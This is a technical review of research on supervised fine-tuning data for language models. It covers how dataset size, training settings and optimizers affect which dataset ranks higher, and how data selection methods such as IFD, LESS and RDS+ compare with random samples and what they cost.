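A larger dataset can appear to hurt performance. Huang and Guo (2025), in *Input-Time Scaling*, trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct separately on 1,000 and 15,000 examples from the same OpenThoughts collection. On ordinary prompts, the model trained on 1,000 examples averaged 68.8% across four benchmarks, while the one trained on 15,000 averaged 59.6%.

They report a setup of 240 updates with 48 examples each. If they used it for both sets, training used each of the 1,000 examples about eleven times but left almost a quarter of the 15,000 unused. The experiment would then test repetition more than the value of new data. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested repetition on long worked solutions. With the number of updates fixed, more passes over a smaller set clearly beat fewer passes over a larger one,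 for every model, benchmark and data source in the study. The best set size depended on the data and the model, and the study found no rule for choosing it in advance.

Raghavendra and colleagues instead fixed the number of passes at three, which gave a model with 7,500 mathematics examples almost four times as many updates as one with 1,000. Some of the rise in their curves may therefore come from longer training. Researchers would need to tune the number of passes separately for each dataset size to find out whether new examples are worth adding. Repeating a small set may well be the better choice for someone with a fixed training budget, but the extra examples could still help someone who can train for longer.

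### What the starting model already knows

Ye and colleagues argue that a few examples are enough only when pretraining has supplied the necessary knowledge. They trained two models of the same size and architecture on LIMO's data. Qwen2.5, whose pretraining included better mathematical data, reached 57.1% on AIME 2024, and the older Qwen1.5 reached 10.0%. This fits their explanation, but some of the gap may have existed before the models were trained on LIMO's data. Training Qwen1.5 on a much larger dataset would show whether it needed more examples or could not reach a high score, but they didn't test this.

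Huang and Guo report a wider gap between two models trained on LIMO's data. Llama 3.1 8B scored 2.5% on AIME 2024, while a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 64.2%. But DeepSeek had already trained that Qwen model on 800,000 examples, many of them solutions by DeepSeek-R1, and it scored 51.3% without LIMO's data in tests by Guha and colleagues.

It is less clear that stronger base models gain less from additional data. On the coding task that Raghavendra and colleagues used, going from 1,000 to 10,000 examples multiplies the fitted score by 1.38 for Llama 2 7B and by 1.10 for Llama 3 8B. But both gain about 4 percentage points, because Llama 3 starts much higher.

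A weaker form of the lesson is still current. *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), an October survey, concludes that fewer than a thousand examples are often enough to improve reasoning substantially. Developers who want the best score still use far more. The Olmo 3 and Instella-MoE teams each used over two million examples for SFT alone, though those examples had to cover many skills besides mathematics.

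## How training settings change which dataset wins

The LIMO and OpenThoughts teams used different scoring as well as different training settings, so we can't tell from their dispute how much the settings mattered. Moon and colleagues changed only the settings and kept the datasets, base model and judge the same.

### LIMA against Alpaca-Longest

They began by surveying papers that had fine-tuned a model on about a thousand general-purpose examples. Ten of these papers used Llama 2 7B, with learning rates from 0.00001 to 0.00005, batch sizes (the number of examples per update) from 8 to 128, and from 3 to 15 epochs. The papers often gave no reason for these choices, which lead to very different amounts of training. Three epochs over 1,000 examples take about 24 updates with a batch size of 128, but 375 with a batch size of 8.

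Moon and colleagues then compared LIMA's 1,000 examples with Alpaca-Longest, the 1,000 longest examples in Alpaca, which had beaten LIMA in the study that introduced it. They trained Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B on each dataset under all 16 combinations of two learning rates, two learning rate schedules (how the rate changes during training), two batch sizes and two numbers of epochs. They then used GPT-4o to compare the models' answers on three sets of test prompts.

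On Llama 2 7B, a study could report either Alpaca-Longest or LIMA as the winner, depending on the training settings it chose. Five of the listed combinations of settings favor Alpaca-Longest and two favor LIMA. Results on Mistral also varied with the settings.

However, Moon and colleagues found that all seven of those combinations produced a worse Llama model than a reference combination did, whichever dataset the model trained on. They compared the models on the 180 prompts of the Koala test set. The two combinations that favor LIMA were especially bad for Alpaca-Longest. Under one of them, the Alpaca-Longest model won only 30 of its 180 comparisons with a model trained on the same data with the reference combination, while the LIMA model won 61 of its equivalent comparisons.

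The best Llama models were trained for 15 epochs with a learning rate of 0.00002 and a batch size of 256. Moon and colleagues write that under those settings, Alpaca-Longest is arguably better than LIMA, as Alpaca-Longest's creators had said. This is partly reassuring, because anyone who had looked for good settings would have rejected the ones that favored LIMA. But in seven of the ten earlier Llama papers, researchers stopped training after 3 epochs, so they may have been comparing undertrained models.

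Good settings also differ between base models. On Mistral, the settings that worked best for Llama produced a slightly worse LIMA model than the reference settings did. Tuning also helped Alpaca-Longest much more than LIMA. Alpaca-Longest's best settings beat the reference settings by 129 wins to 45, while LIMA's best won by 93 to 75. Comparing the two datasets at the reference settings would have greatly understated how good a model Alpaca-Longest can produce.

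Close results in this study are somewhat uncertain. Moon and colleagues report no repeat runs with new random seeds, and when they tried the cheaper GPT-4o mini as judge, its verdicts correlated with GPT-4o's at only 0.56.

### Why a small change in learning rate can reverse a result

The clearest reversal in dataset rankings comes from pretraining. In *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested 23 pretraining datasets that differed in their sources, quality filters or removal of repetitive text. In one comparison, they trained 125-million-parameter GPT-2 models on either DCLM, a large web dataset, or a version of DCLM with a stricter limit on repetition, using two similar learning rates. At the lower rate, models trained on the original DCLM predicted held-out text better and had higher average accuracy on five benchmarks. At the slightly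 higher rate, the order reversed. Both rates were close to the best, and the comparison used three seeds, so a poorly chosen learning rate or chance is unlikely to explain the reversal.

The learning rate also changed which dataset won for 1-billion-parameter models trained on text sorted by a quality filter. At a learning rate of 0.003, a dataset with 70% of its text from the filter's upper groups and 30% from its lowest group appeared best. After Wang and colleagues tuned the learning rate for each dataset, an even split did better.

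A simplified calculation shows how a flip can happen. Suppose that training consists of a single update. With learning rate $\eta$, it changes the weights from $\theta$ to $\theta - \eta\nabla\ell$, where $\nabla\ell$ is the gradient of the training loss. The change in validation loss, the model's prediction error on held-out text, is then approximately

$$\Delta\ell_{\text{val}} \approx -\eta\, g + \frac{\eta^2}{2}\, h, \qquad g = \nabla\ell_{\text{val}}\cdot\nabla\ell, \qquad h = \nabla\ell^{\top} H\, \nabla\ell$$

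The number $g$ is large when the direction that reduces the training loss also reduces the validation loss. $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the validation loss, so $h$ measures how sharply that loss curves upward along the update. Doubling the learning rate doubles the decrease in validation loss from $g$ but quadruples the increase from $h$.

In an invented example, dataset A has $g = 1.0$ and $h = 100$, while dataset B has $g = 0.8$ and $h = 20$. A's update points in a better direction, but its curvature is higher.

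| Learning rate | Change in loss with A | Change in loss with B | Better dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | −0.00095 | −0.00079 | A |
| 0.005 | −0.00375 | −0.00375 | Tie |
| 0.01 | −0.00500 | −0.00700 | B |

The tie comes where A's advantage in direction equals its disadvantage in curvature:

$$\eta = \frac{2(g_A - g_B)}{h_A - h_B} = \frac{2 \times 0.2}{80} = 0.005$$

Each dataset also has its own best learning rate, $g/h$, at which the loss falls by $g^2/(2h)$. The best rate is 0.01 for A, which lowers the loss by 0.005, and 0.04 for B, which lowers it by 0.016. B is therefore better for anyone who tunes the learning rate, even though A is better at a rate of 0.001.

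Batch size also affects this calculation, because smaller batches give noisier gradients and the noise adds to $h$. In the experiments, changing the learning rate disturbed the rankings more than changing the batch size did. Real training takes thousands of updates, and $g$ and $h$ change along the way, so the formula explains why flips are possible but can't predict where they will occur.

### Tuning the settings for each dataset

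Both groups of researchers recommend comparing datasets at their own best settings. The claim that A beats B then becomes

$$\max_{s}\ \text{score}(A;\ \text{model, method, } s, \text{ benchmark}) > \max_{s}\ \text{score}(B;\ \text{model, method, } s, \text{ benchmark})$$

where $s$ ranges over the settings tried. Wang and colleagues argue that this matches how developers work: they tune the settings before an expensive final run, so they need to know how well a dataset can do after tuning.

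But tuning takes a lot of compute. For their larger models, Wang and colleagues searched a grid of 72 combinations of learning rate, batch size and weight decay (a setting that keeps weights small). Post-training runs usually need much less compute, and some researchers tune them. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025), for example, compares 21 preference datasets using DPO with three learning rates and two values of $\beta$. The datasets being compared need the same amount of tuning, because the best of many noisy runs tends to look better than the best of a few.

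How much it matters to tune the learning rate for SFT may depend on whether training uses LoRA. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026), in *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, trained nine models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters on four datasets from business customers, using 5,000 examples from each. With LoRA, a learning rate of 0.001 was close to the best for every dataset and model size, and using it everywhere raised the loss by less than 0.01 compared with tuning each case. With full fine-tuning, the best rate was around 0.00003, and it was about twice as high for the datasets with the most text as for those with the least.

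These results suggest that using the same learning rate for every dataset is a minor problem with LoRA and a larger one with full fine-tuning. But the four datasets taught different tasks, each with its own test, so the study couldn't test whether the learning rate changes which of two datasets for the same task wins. Every training example had also passed its task's evaluation, so the datasets were probably more similar in quality than the ones people usually want to compare.

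Tuning also requires deciding what counts as best. O'Neill and colleagues trained separate models for one, two, four and eight epochs. Validation loss reached its lowest point by about two epochs and then rose, but an AI judge's scores on the trained task stayed level or improved up to eight. Some models became much worse at following general instructions. In one case, IFEval accuracy fell from 73% after two epochs to 34% after eight. The right number of epochs therefore depends on whether the developer cares more about the trained task or about following general instructions.

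The choice of measure may affect whether a large dataset beats a small one. O'Neill and colleagues found that 10,000 different examples gave a lower validation loss than 5,000 repeated ones in all 12 comparisons, with the same total number of examples processed. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* found the reverse using benchmark scores. The two studies also used different data, so either difference could explain the disagreement. The second study offers a practical sign of when to stop repeating examples, based on how accurately the model predicts the tokens in its training data.

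### A tiny learning rate as a shortcut

Wang and colleagues also propose a substitute for tuning that takes less compute. They train a small model on each dataset with a learning rate of 0.00001 to 0.000001, about a tenth to a hundredth of the usual rate, and rank the datasets by validation loss. The resulting models perform poorly, but they are used only to rank the datasets.

To test this, they used three kinds of small model, with 70 to 125 million parameters, to predict how the 23 datasets would rank on a tuned 774-million-parameter GPT-2. The Spearman correlation between the predicted and actual rankings was below 0.75 at standard learning rates, but above 0.92 for all three at rates below 0.0001. A tiny learning rate also raised the correlation above 0.95 when the target was a 1-billion-parameter model from another family. So the order of the datasets under tuned settings seems to carry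 over fairly well between models, even though the order under fixed settings can change with the choice of settings within a single model.

The one-step formula explains part of this success. When $\eta$ is tiny, the term with $h$ almost disappears and $g$ determines how the datasets rank. Wang and colleagues measured the sum of $g$ over the first 2,000 updates and found that it ranked the datasets almost identically in the small and large GPT-2 models.

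But the formula doesn't guarantee that $g$ will pick the dataset that is best after tuning. In the invented example, A wins at a tiny learning rate, even though B is better after tuning. Wang and colleagues prove a guarantee for very wide random-feature models, simplified networks that train only their last layer, if training is long enough. For real language models, the evidence is their experiments, which used AdamW, a single pass through the data, and models of at most 1 billion parameters.

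It isn't clear that the shortcut would work in post-training. Wang and colleagues leave repeated passes over the data, which are common in SFT, to future work. A short SFT run with a tiny learning rate may also change a model's answers too little for a judge to tell two datasets apart. The two runs could still differ in validation loss, but that would help only if lower loss predicted the behavior developers want. O'Neill and colleagues found that lower loss went with answers that were judged better when the model, dataset and training method stayed the same. That may not hold when comparing two datasets, because the dataset changes.

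### Changing the optimizer

The optimizer could matter as much as the learning rate. AdamW adjusts the step for each weight separately. Muon, a newer optimizer, treats each matrix of weights as a whole and makes the update about equally strong in all its directions. Very few experiments show whether switching optimizers changes the ranking of post-training datasets.

The closest test is again from pretraining. Fan, Abdollahpoorrostam and Jaggi (2026), in *OptiSelect*, write that no earlier work had studied how optimizers affect which data a selection method prefers. At every update, their method takes twice as many examples as it needs, scores each by how much it should help on a set of target tasks, and trains on a higher-scoring half. They compared this with random batches under five optimizers. The table gives the reduction in loss on the target tasks, so a positive number means selection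 helped.

| Optimizer | Gain from selection, 124M parameters | Gain from selection, 720M parameters |
|---|---|---|
| AdEMAMix | 0.135 | 0.096 |
| AdamW | 0.119 | 0.104 |
| Sophia | 0.028 | 0.023 |
| Lion | 0.018 | −0.004 |
| Muon | −0.015 | 0.049 |

Selected data beat random data with AdamW and AdEMAMix, but gave almost no gain with Lion. Fan and colleagues trained only one model per condition, so the smallest differences in the table, including their signs, could be noise.

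They attribute Lion's result to how it computes updates. Lion keeps only the sign of each weight's update, and that sign depends mostly on earlier gradients. A single example rarely changes it, so most examples receive similar scores and the selection is close to random.

The table doesn't isolate the optimizer's effect on the value of data, because changing the optimizer also changed the scoring rule and therefore the selected examples. When Fan and colleagues trained with Muon but scored the examples by AdamW's rule, selection worked better than with Muon's own rule. Muon's poor result at 124 million parameters may therefore be due more to the scoring rule than to how well Muon can use good data. The scoring rule and optimizer can also be mismatched in earlier methods. According to *OPUS* (2026), many of those that select data during training score examples by their raw gradients, which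 implicitly assumes plain gradient descent.

Researchers have compared optimizers on several post-training datasets, though with a different aim. In *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?*, Qu, Huang and Horvath (2026) fully fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on data for mathematics, coding and commonsense reasoning, tuning the learning rate for each optimizer and task. Replacing Adam with Muon lowered the mathematics score from 61.7% to 57.4% and the coding score from 35.6% to 34.4%, but left commonsense reasoning unchanged at about 67.5%. With LoRA, the two optimizers' mathematics scores were almost equal. Qu and colleagues attribute the drops to a mismatch with Llama's pretraining, which used Adam. In smaller models that they pretrained themselves, full fine-tuning worked best with the optimizer used in pretraining.

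O'Neill and colleagues found no such penalty when they fully fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3. Muon's validation loss was equal to or slightly lower than AdamW's on all four datasets, and the judged task scores were about equal. But Muon's best learning rate was about a third of AdamW's, so comparing the two at AdamW's best rate would have made Muon look bad.

In *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap*, Li, Gai and colleagues (2026) varied the pretraining optimizer instead. They pretrained models of 30 to 600 million parameters with Muon and with AdamW, fine-tuned them on four datasets, and measured how much the models learned and forgot. Models pretrained with Muon did better after a small amount of pretraining, and models pretrained with AdamW did better after a large amount. The amount at which AdamW took the lead depended on the fine-tuning dataset, so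 for some amounts of pretraining, Muon does better on one dataset and AdamW does better on another.

These studies show that optimizers and datasets interact, but none of them tests whether the better of two datasets for the same skill stays better when the optimizer changes. That would take four sets of runs, one for each pairing of dataset and optimizer, with the learning rate tuned in each. This is starting to matter in practice because some leading open models, such as Kimi K2, were pretrained with Muon, while many familiar data lessons come from models pretrained with other optimizers, such as Llama 2.

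## Whether automatic selection beats a random sample

Automatic selection methods score every example in a data pool and keep the ones with the best scores. A fair test of these methods needs a suitable baseline as well as suitable settings. The natural baseline is a random sample of the same size, which requires no scoring and can be very good if the pool is good.

General selection aims to find examples that would improve any assistant, while targeted selection uses a small set of queries from a particular task to find examples suited to that task. A targeted method therefore has information about the test that a random sample lacks.

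### How the methods score examples

The most direct general method is to get ratings from another language model. AlpaGasus, for example, uses GPT-3.5 to rate each example from 1 to 5 and keeps the highest-rated ones. Others use a model's own predictions. They may rank examples by perplexity and keep either those with the highest perplexity or those in the middle of the range.

Instruction-following difficulty (IFD) measures how much an instruction helps a model predict the answer:

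$$\text{IFD}(Q, A) = \frac{s(A \mid Q)}{s(A)}$$

Here $s(A \mid Q)$ is the model's average loss per token on answer $A$ after it has read instruction $Q$, and $s(A)$ is its loss on the answer alone. If reading the instruction cuts the loss from 2.0 to 1.0, the score is 0.5, and if it cuts the loss only to 1.8, the score is 0.9. The method keeps the examples with the highest scores, on the theory that the model has most to learn where the instruction helps it least. An answer unrelated to its instruction would also score high.

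LESS is a targeted method based on gradients. It first trains the model briefly on a random part of the pool and saves several checkpoints $\theta_t$. It then estimates how much training on a candidate example $z$ would help with a query $q$:

$$\text{influence}(q, z) = \sum_t \bar{\eta}_t \cos\big(\nabla \ell(\theta_t; q),\ \Gamma(\theta_t; z)\big)$$

Here $\nabla \ell(\theta_t; q)$ is the gradient of the loss on the query, $\Gamma(\theta_t; z)$ is the candidate's gradient as the Adam optimizer would rescale it, and $\bar{\eta}_t$ is the average learning rate around that checkpoint. The cosine is close to 1 when the two gradients point in nearly the same direction. LESS estimates a quantity similar to $g$ in the one-update calculation for learning rates, but for one example at a time.

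Embedding methods are also targeted but need no gradients. They turn each text into a vector, so that similar texts have similar vectors, and keep the examples closest to the queries.

### RDS+ step by step

The embedding method with the best results at large scale is RDS+, which Ivison, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning*, developed from earlier methods. It works as follows:

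1. Collect some queries from the target task. Ivison and colleagues used 8 for GSM8K and 500 for SQuAD, a test of finding answers in Wikipedia passages.
2. Run a language model over every query and every example in the pool. Its last layer produces one vector per token.
3. Average the vectors for each text, giving token $i$ of $L$ the weight $w_i = i/(1 + 2 + \dots + L)$. In a text of four tokens, the weights are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. Later tokens count for more because the model reads from left to right, so their vectors reflect more of the text.
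4. Compute the cosine similarity between each query and each example in the pool.
5. Let the queries take turns. Each one adds the most similar example that is still available, until the dataset is full.

The last step, round-robin selection, gives each query an equal share of the dataset. With 8 queries and room for 10,000 examples, it takes 1,250 for each query, so matches for a single query can't fill the dataset.

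To select data for several tasks at once, RDS+ scores each example for each task by its highest similarity to any of that task's queries. It then cycles through the tasks, picking the highest-scoring remaining example for each. When Ivison and colleagues averaged the scores across tasks instead, the trained model's average result fell from 50.9 to 47.9. Similarities were generally higher for GSM8K, a mathematics benchmark, than for AlpacaEval, in which an AI judge compares chat answers, so averaging probably selected too much mathematics and too little chat.

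### General selection against random samples

Diddee and Ippolito tested four general methods on the original 7-billion-parameter Llama: AlpaGasus, IFD, keeping the longest responses, and DEITA, which favors examples unlike those already chosen. They selected between 1,000 and 10,000 examples from each of four datasets and repeated the random baseline with three seeds. Only DEITA consistently beat random samples on AlpacaEval, and its lead shrank as the number of selected examples grew.

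On Dolly, a dataset of 15,000 examples, IFD was the best of the four methods when selecting fewer examples and the worst when selecting 10,000. But any two sets of 10,000 examples from Dolly share at least 5,000, so differences between methods at that size should be small, and noise could easily change their order.

Diddee and Ippolito also drew random samples from only the examples that no method had chosen. Models trained on these samples did worse than the others in most tests. This suggests that the methods find useful examples, but an ordinary random sample may contain enough of them to work just as well.

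In *Rethinking Data Selection at Scale*, Xia, Yu and colleagues (2024) used much larger pools. One was OpenHermes 2.5, which has over a million examples, and the other was about 440,000 English conversations from WildChat, a collection of real chats with ChatGPT. They selected 10,000 examples with each of six methods, trained Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B on them, and averaged the scores on five benchmarks. They drew five random samples per pool but ran each selection method once.

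| Selection method | Qwen2, OpenHermes | Llama 3, OpenHermes | Qwen2, WildChat | Llama 3, WildChat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random (range of five) | 57.0–59.3 | 51.6–54.0 | 58.5–59.6 | 52.8–54.4 |
| IFD | 55.1 | 48.7 | 57.4 | 53.1 |
| LESS | 55.5 | 50.8 | 53.8 | 53.5 |
| Cross-entropy (highest total loss) | 54.0 | 47.6 | 60.4 | 54.1 |
| SelectIT (the model's own ratings) | 58.0 | 51.8 | 58.7 | 51.2 |
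| DiverseEvol (unlike earlier choices) | 59.6 | 53.5 | 59.7 | 52.1 |
| ZIP (little repetition) | 58.8 | 52.9 | 60.5 | 54.6 |

Of the table's 24 results for selection methods, five are higher than all five random samples and ten are lower than all five. If the methods were no different from random selection, about four results would fall in each group. Selection therefore beat all the random samples about as often as expected by chance, but did worse than all of them more often than that. Cross-entropy was the worst method on OpenHermes and the second best on WildChat for both models, so the ranking of the methods also depended on the pool.

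Xia and colleagues also report that no method did significantly better than random samples. However, their test seems to combine scores from all the benchmarks, and those scores range from about 30 to over 80, so it would probably miss a real gain of one or two points. The comparison was also unfair to LESS, which needs a target task. They used 1,000 random examples from the data pool as its queries, so it could only select examples for their resemblance to the pool.

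Ivison and colleagues used a still larger pool, the 5.8 million examples available to the developers of the Tülu 2 model, as well as a random 200,000 of them. They trained Llama 2 7B and averaged its scores on seven benchmarks. For the first two columns below, they selected 10,000 examples for each benchmark and trained a separate model on each set. For the last column, they trained a single model on 326,000 examples meant to suit all seven benchmarks. The scores for random selection are means of three runs, each with a new sample, and the other scores come from single runs.

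| Selection method | 10,000 from 200,000 | 10,000 from 5.8 million | 326,000 from 5.8 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, unbalanced | 40.9 | 40.7 | 44.5 |
| Random, balanced | 42.2 | 41.1 | 47.5 |
| Highest perplexity | 34.2 | 30.4 | 36.6 |
| Middle perplexity | 39.4 | 38.9 | 41.3 |
| IFD | 38.7 | 35.8 | 35.7 |
| LESS | 44.2 | not run | not run |
| Embedding (GTR model) | 42.1 | 46.4 | 48.0 |
| RDS+ | 46.4 | 50.5 | 50.9 |

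The general methods, perplexity and IFD, did worse than both kinds of random sample every time. A balanced sample takes equal numbers from each source in the pool as far as possible, while an unbalanced one takes about 70% from Open Orca, by far the largest source. At 326,000 examples, the balanced sample scored 3.0 points higher than the unbalanced one, and RDS+ scored 3.4 points higher than the balanced one. Comparing RDS+ only with an unbalanced sample would have made its advantage look almost twice as large.

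### Why difficulty scores can do worse than chance

IFD averaged 35.7, but its results were very uneven across benchmarks. On AlpacaEval, the IFD model scored 57.4, compared with 43.2 for balanced random data and 45.6 for RDS+. On SQuAD, it scored 17.0, compared with 87.9 for balanced random data and 89.0 for RDS+. IFD's average was 12 points below the balanced random baseline's, and SQuAD alone accounts for about 10 of those points.

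The likely cause is the style of the selected data. Ivison and colleagues found that IFD favored ShareGPT, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT. Training on such data tends to raise AlpacaEval scores. But SQuAD is scored by word overlap with a short reference answer, so a correct answer in a long, chatty reply can score badly. IFD may have mostly selected for style in this experiment.

A flawed score can select worse examples when the pool is larger. Choosing 10,000 examples from 200,000 keeps the top 5%, while choosing them from 5.8 million keeps the top 0.2%. If the most extreme scores tend to belong to odd or broken examples, more of those examples will be selected from the larger pool. The results fit this explanation. With the larger pool, the average fell by 2.9 points for IFD and by 3.8 points for the highest-perplexity examples. Xia and colleagues report that the instructions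 IFD selected from OpenHermes averaged only 42 tokens.

Scoring examples one at a time can also produce a dataset with too little variety. *Rethinking Data Selection*, a paper on the ICLR conference's site, reports that difficulty scores always did worse than random selection on text-generation tasks because random samples covered the range of inputs better. Selecting examples from clusters to represent the whole pool matched or beat random selection on Llama 3 8B and OLMo 2 7B.

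Xia and colleagues tried a similar fix on OpenHermes, grouping the examples into clusters and taking the highest-scoring ones from each. This raised the cross-entropy method's average by 4.9 points on Llama 3 and 3.2 on Qwen2, while the effects on IFD, LESS and SelectIT were smaller and mixed. But even with clustering, none of the four methods beat the average random sample on either model.

Xia and colleagues got better results with Llama 3 when they used a much simpler rule, selecting examples by length within each cluster. The model averaged 56.2 on OpenHermes and 55.5 on WildChat, higher than with any of the random samples. Under the same rule, Qwen2 did about as well as with random data. Longer examples also contain more text, so the same number of them gives a model more training.

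### Targeted selection

RDS+ is the clearest success in these comparisons. It beat balanced random samples by 4.2 points when choosing from 200,000 examples and by 9.4 when choosing from 5.8 million. A larger pool is more likely to contain close matches for each query, which helps if similarity to the queries is a good guide to usefulness.

RDS+ had a smaller lead when one dataset was used for all seven benchmarks. Over half of that lead came from GSM8K, where RDS+ scored 35.2 and balanced random data scored 21.8. RDS+ did slightly worse on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

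Ivison and colleagues then changed the pool and the base model. They selected 939,000 examples from the 4.8 million behind Tülu 3 and trained Llama 3.1 8B. RDS+ averaged 76.1, compared with 74.7 for balanced random data and 73.3 for the dataset Tülu 3's developers put together. RDS+ still beat random data, but its lead shrank to 1.4 points, most of which came from AlpacaEval. The RDS+ score is again from a single run, so a lead this small is weak evidence.

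It is less clear that RDS+ works for general selection. Ivison and colleagues tested this by replacing the benchmark queries with prompts from Arena Hard, a set of difficult chat requests. On the Tülu 2 pool, this worked almost as well as using the benchmarks' own queries, averaging 50.4. They concluded that a good set of queries can produce data that generalizes to unseen tasks. On the Tülu 3 pool, however, the same queries averaged 67.3, more than 7 points below random data. They tried WildChat queries only on the Tülu 2 pool, where the average was 47.8, about the same as balanced random data. The method's success depends heavily on how well the queries represent the eventual test.

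Even when the target is known, the best targeted method varies. *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection* (ICML 2026) separates how a method represents examples from how it selects them. It compares LESS, RDS+ and a simple embedding model on five tasks, all with round-robin selection. The main experiments used Llama 2 7B, a pool of about 200,000 examples from Tülu 2, and three seeds for every method, including random selection.

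LESS did best on three tasks and RDS+ on GSM8K, while random samples were competitive on coding. RDS+ and the simple embeddings often matched or beat LESS on mathematics, coding and reasoning when the data came from a newer pool, Dolci Instruct. LESS still did best there on TyDiQA, a multilingual question-answering test. These patterns held fairly well across five base models, so the pool seems to have mattered more than the model in this study.

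The same study casts doubt on using loss to judge selected data. For each similarity measure, it sorted the pool into ten groups by similarity to the queries and trained a model on 500 examples from each group. Only LESS's similarities reliably predicted the model's loss on the queries. Yet on four of the five tasks, the simple embeddings' closest group gave better scores than LESS's closest group, despite a much higher loss.

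Selection helped most with small budgets, and random samples tended to catch up as the number of examples rose from 500 to 10,000. Selection also produced large gains in the 5.8-million-example pool. Both results make sense if the advantage of targeted selection depends on how small a share of the pool it keeps, since taking more examples from a fixed pool means accepting poorer matches and a larger pool makes better ones available.

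Beating a random sample also doesn't prove the training was worthwhile. For Qwen3 4B on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection* found that the base model did better without fine-tuning. The model may have had little to learn from the pool, or its pretraining data may have included test questions.

### What selection costs

When the pool is small, training on all of it can cost less than selecting a subset. Diddee and Ippolito estimated the price of each step on rented hardware. Training on all 52,000 Alpaca examples cost about $16, while selecting from them cost about $13 with AlpaGasus, $34 with DEITA and $111 with IFD. Across their four datasets, selecting with IFD cost two to seven times as much as training on the full dataset.

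Ivison and colleagues report that *Compute-Constrained Data Selection*, a 2024 study by Yin and Rush, found that common selection methods did worse than random selection once the computation needed to run them was included. They point out that the study used a fairly small pool, targeted one task at a time and made a single pass over the training data, and they argue that selection can be worthwhile at larger scale.

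Their argument depends on how the two costs grow. Let $N$ be the number of parameters in the model, $P$ the number of examples in the pool and $D$ the number selected. Ivison and colleagues estimate the cost of RDS+ as $2 \times 2048 \times 2NP$ operations, and the cost of training for two epochs as $2 \times 2048 \times 6ND$, where 2,048 is the maximum number of tokens per example. Therefore

$$\frac{\text{cost of selection}}{\text{cost of training}} = \frac{P}{3D}$$

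With a pool of 5.8 million examples, selecting 10,000 takes about 190 times as much compute as training on them. Selecting 326,000 takes about 6 times as much compute as training on them, and selecting 2.5 million takes less than training on them. A comparison with random data has to include the compute used for selection. With the compute needed to select and train on 326,000 examples, a developer could train on about 2.3 million random ones.

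Ivison and colleagues found that RDS+ became more efficient than random selection at roughly 326,000 examples. Above that size, it scored about two points higher on average while using less computation. At 326,000 examples it already matched training on the entire pool (50.9 versus 50.8), and with over a million it did better. Only a few developers train on so much data, but they spend the most on training.

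Using a smaller model to select data can save compute, but size alone doesn't show which small models will select well. When Ivison and colleagues used RDS+ to choose data for eight models, the average score was 63.0 with Llama 2 7B as the selector and 61.9 with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection* tests even smaller selectors with LESS, which takes more compute than RDS+ because it uses gradients. Two selectors with 135 million parameters matched or beat random samples on all five tasks, but one with 160 million was no better than random on several.

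### Filtering for quality and coverage

Developers also use selection to remove bad examples. *ZGCM-1* (2026) describes a 7-billion-parameter open model whose developers filtered their SFT data with rules and model-based quality ratings. Removing about half of the candidate examples raised the average score over six benchmarks from 67.78 to 68.83, and the developers concluded that quality matters more than volume.

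Those figures are weaker evidence than the conclusion suggests. The score on BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, rose by 10.1 points, which alone would raise the six-benchmark average by 1.7. The average rose by only 1.05, so the other five benchmarks must have fallen by about 0.8 points on average. The comparison is also with the full pool, not with a random half.

General selection may do better when it considers quality and coverage together. *H-MSAE* (Cui, Cui and colleagues, 2026) uses a small neural network to identify thousands of concepts in a pool of 939,000 Tülu 3 examples, then builds a dataset one example at a time. It gives each candidate credit for the concepts it covers, with less credit for concepts the dataset already covers well, and adjusts that credit up or down by a quality score. Because short examples tend to get higher quality scores, the method also sets quotas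 for different lengths.

The study selected 50,000 examples and trained three sizes of Qwen3 on them. Half of the final score comes from six benchmarks with objectively checkable answers, and half comes from three chat tests scored by an AI judge.

| Training data | Qwen3 1.7B | Qwen3 4B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 939,000 examples | 44.7 | 57.2 | 56.5 |
| Random 50,000 | 43.3 | 55.5 | 57.3 |
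| IFD | 44.3 | 56.6 | 60.2 |
| H-MSAE | 46.3 | 58.2 | 61.6 |

H-MSAE beat the random sample at all three sizes, and so did IFD, despite its failures in earlier studies. But every figure in the table comes from a single run, and the random baseline for the 8-billion-parameter model looks like an unlucky run. Trained on random data, that model scored 70.4% on GSM8K, 13 points below the 4-billion-parameter model trained the same way.

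The best evidence for H-MSAE is a separate test on the 4-billion-parameter model with three seeds. Cui and colleagues gave the random samples the same length quotas as the selected data, so a preference for longer examples couldn't explain the result. H-MSAE averaged 58.9 and random selection 56.6, with standard deviations of 0.1 and 0.7. Choosing the data took over seven hours on one GPU.

With Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B as base models, H-MSAE again had a higher final score than random data, by 1.5 and 2.2 points in single runs, but only because of the chat tests. Random data did better on the six benchmarks with checkable answers for both models. For Llama, random data had the highest average on those benchmarks of all nine ways of choosing the 50,000 examples.

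## Whether good data for one model is good for another

Selected data often helps some base models more than others, as it did for H-MSAE. A test on a few models can't show how common this is. In a much larger experiment, Harada and colleagues trained many base models on the same datasets in the same way.

Of the study's 1,070 attempted training runs, 1,059 succeeded. The 12 base models have about 7 to 9 billion parameters and come from English, Chinese and Japanese projects. The 10 datasets cover general chat (Alpaca, LIMA and UltraChat), coding, mathematics and the academic tasks of FLAN. The main comparison trained every base model on 1,000 random examples from each dataset, with both full fine-tuning and LoRA, and measured how much each model's scores changed on 12 benchmarks. The results are mainly for 10 base models, because evaluation problems affected the other two.

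### What the models had in common

Harada and colleagues put the models' results in one table, with a row for each pairing of model and dataset and a column for each benchmark. They then used principal component analysis to look for a few underlying patterns that together explain most of the variation in the table. About five patterns explained over 90% of it. They conclude that the datasets affected different models in fairly similar ways.

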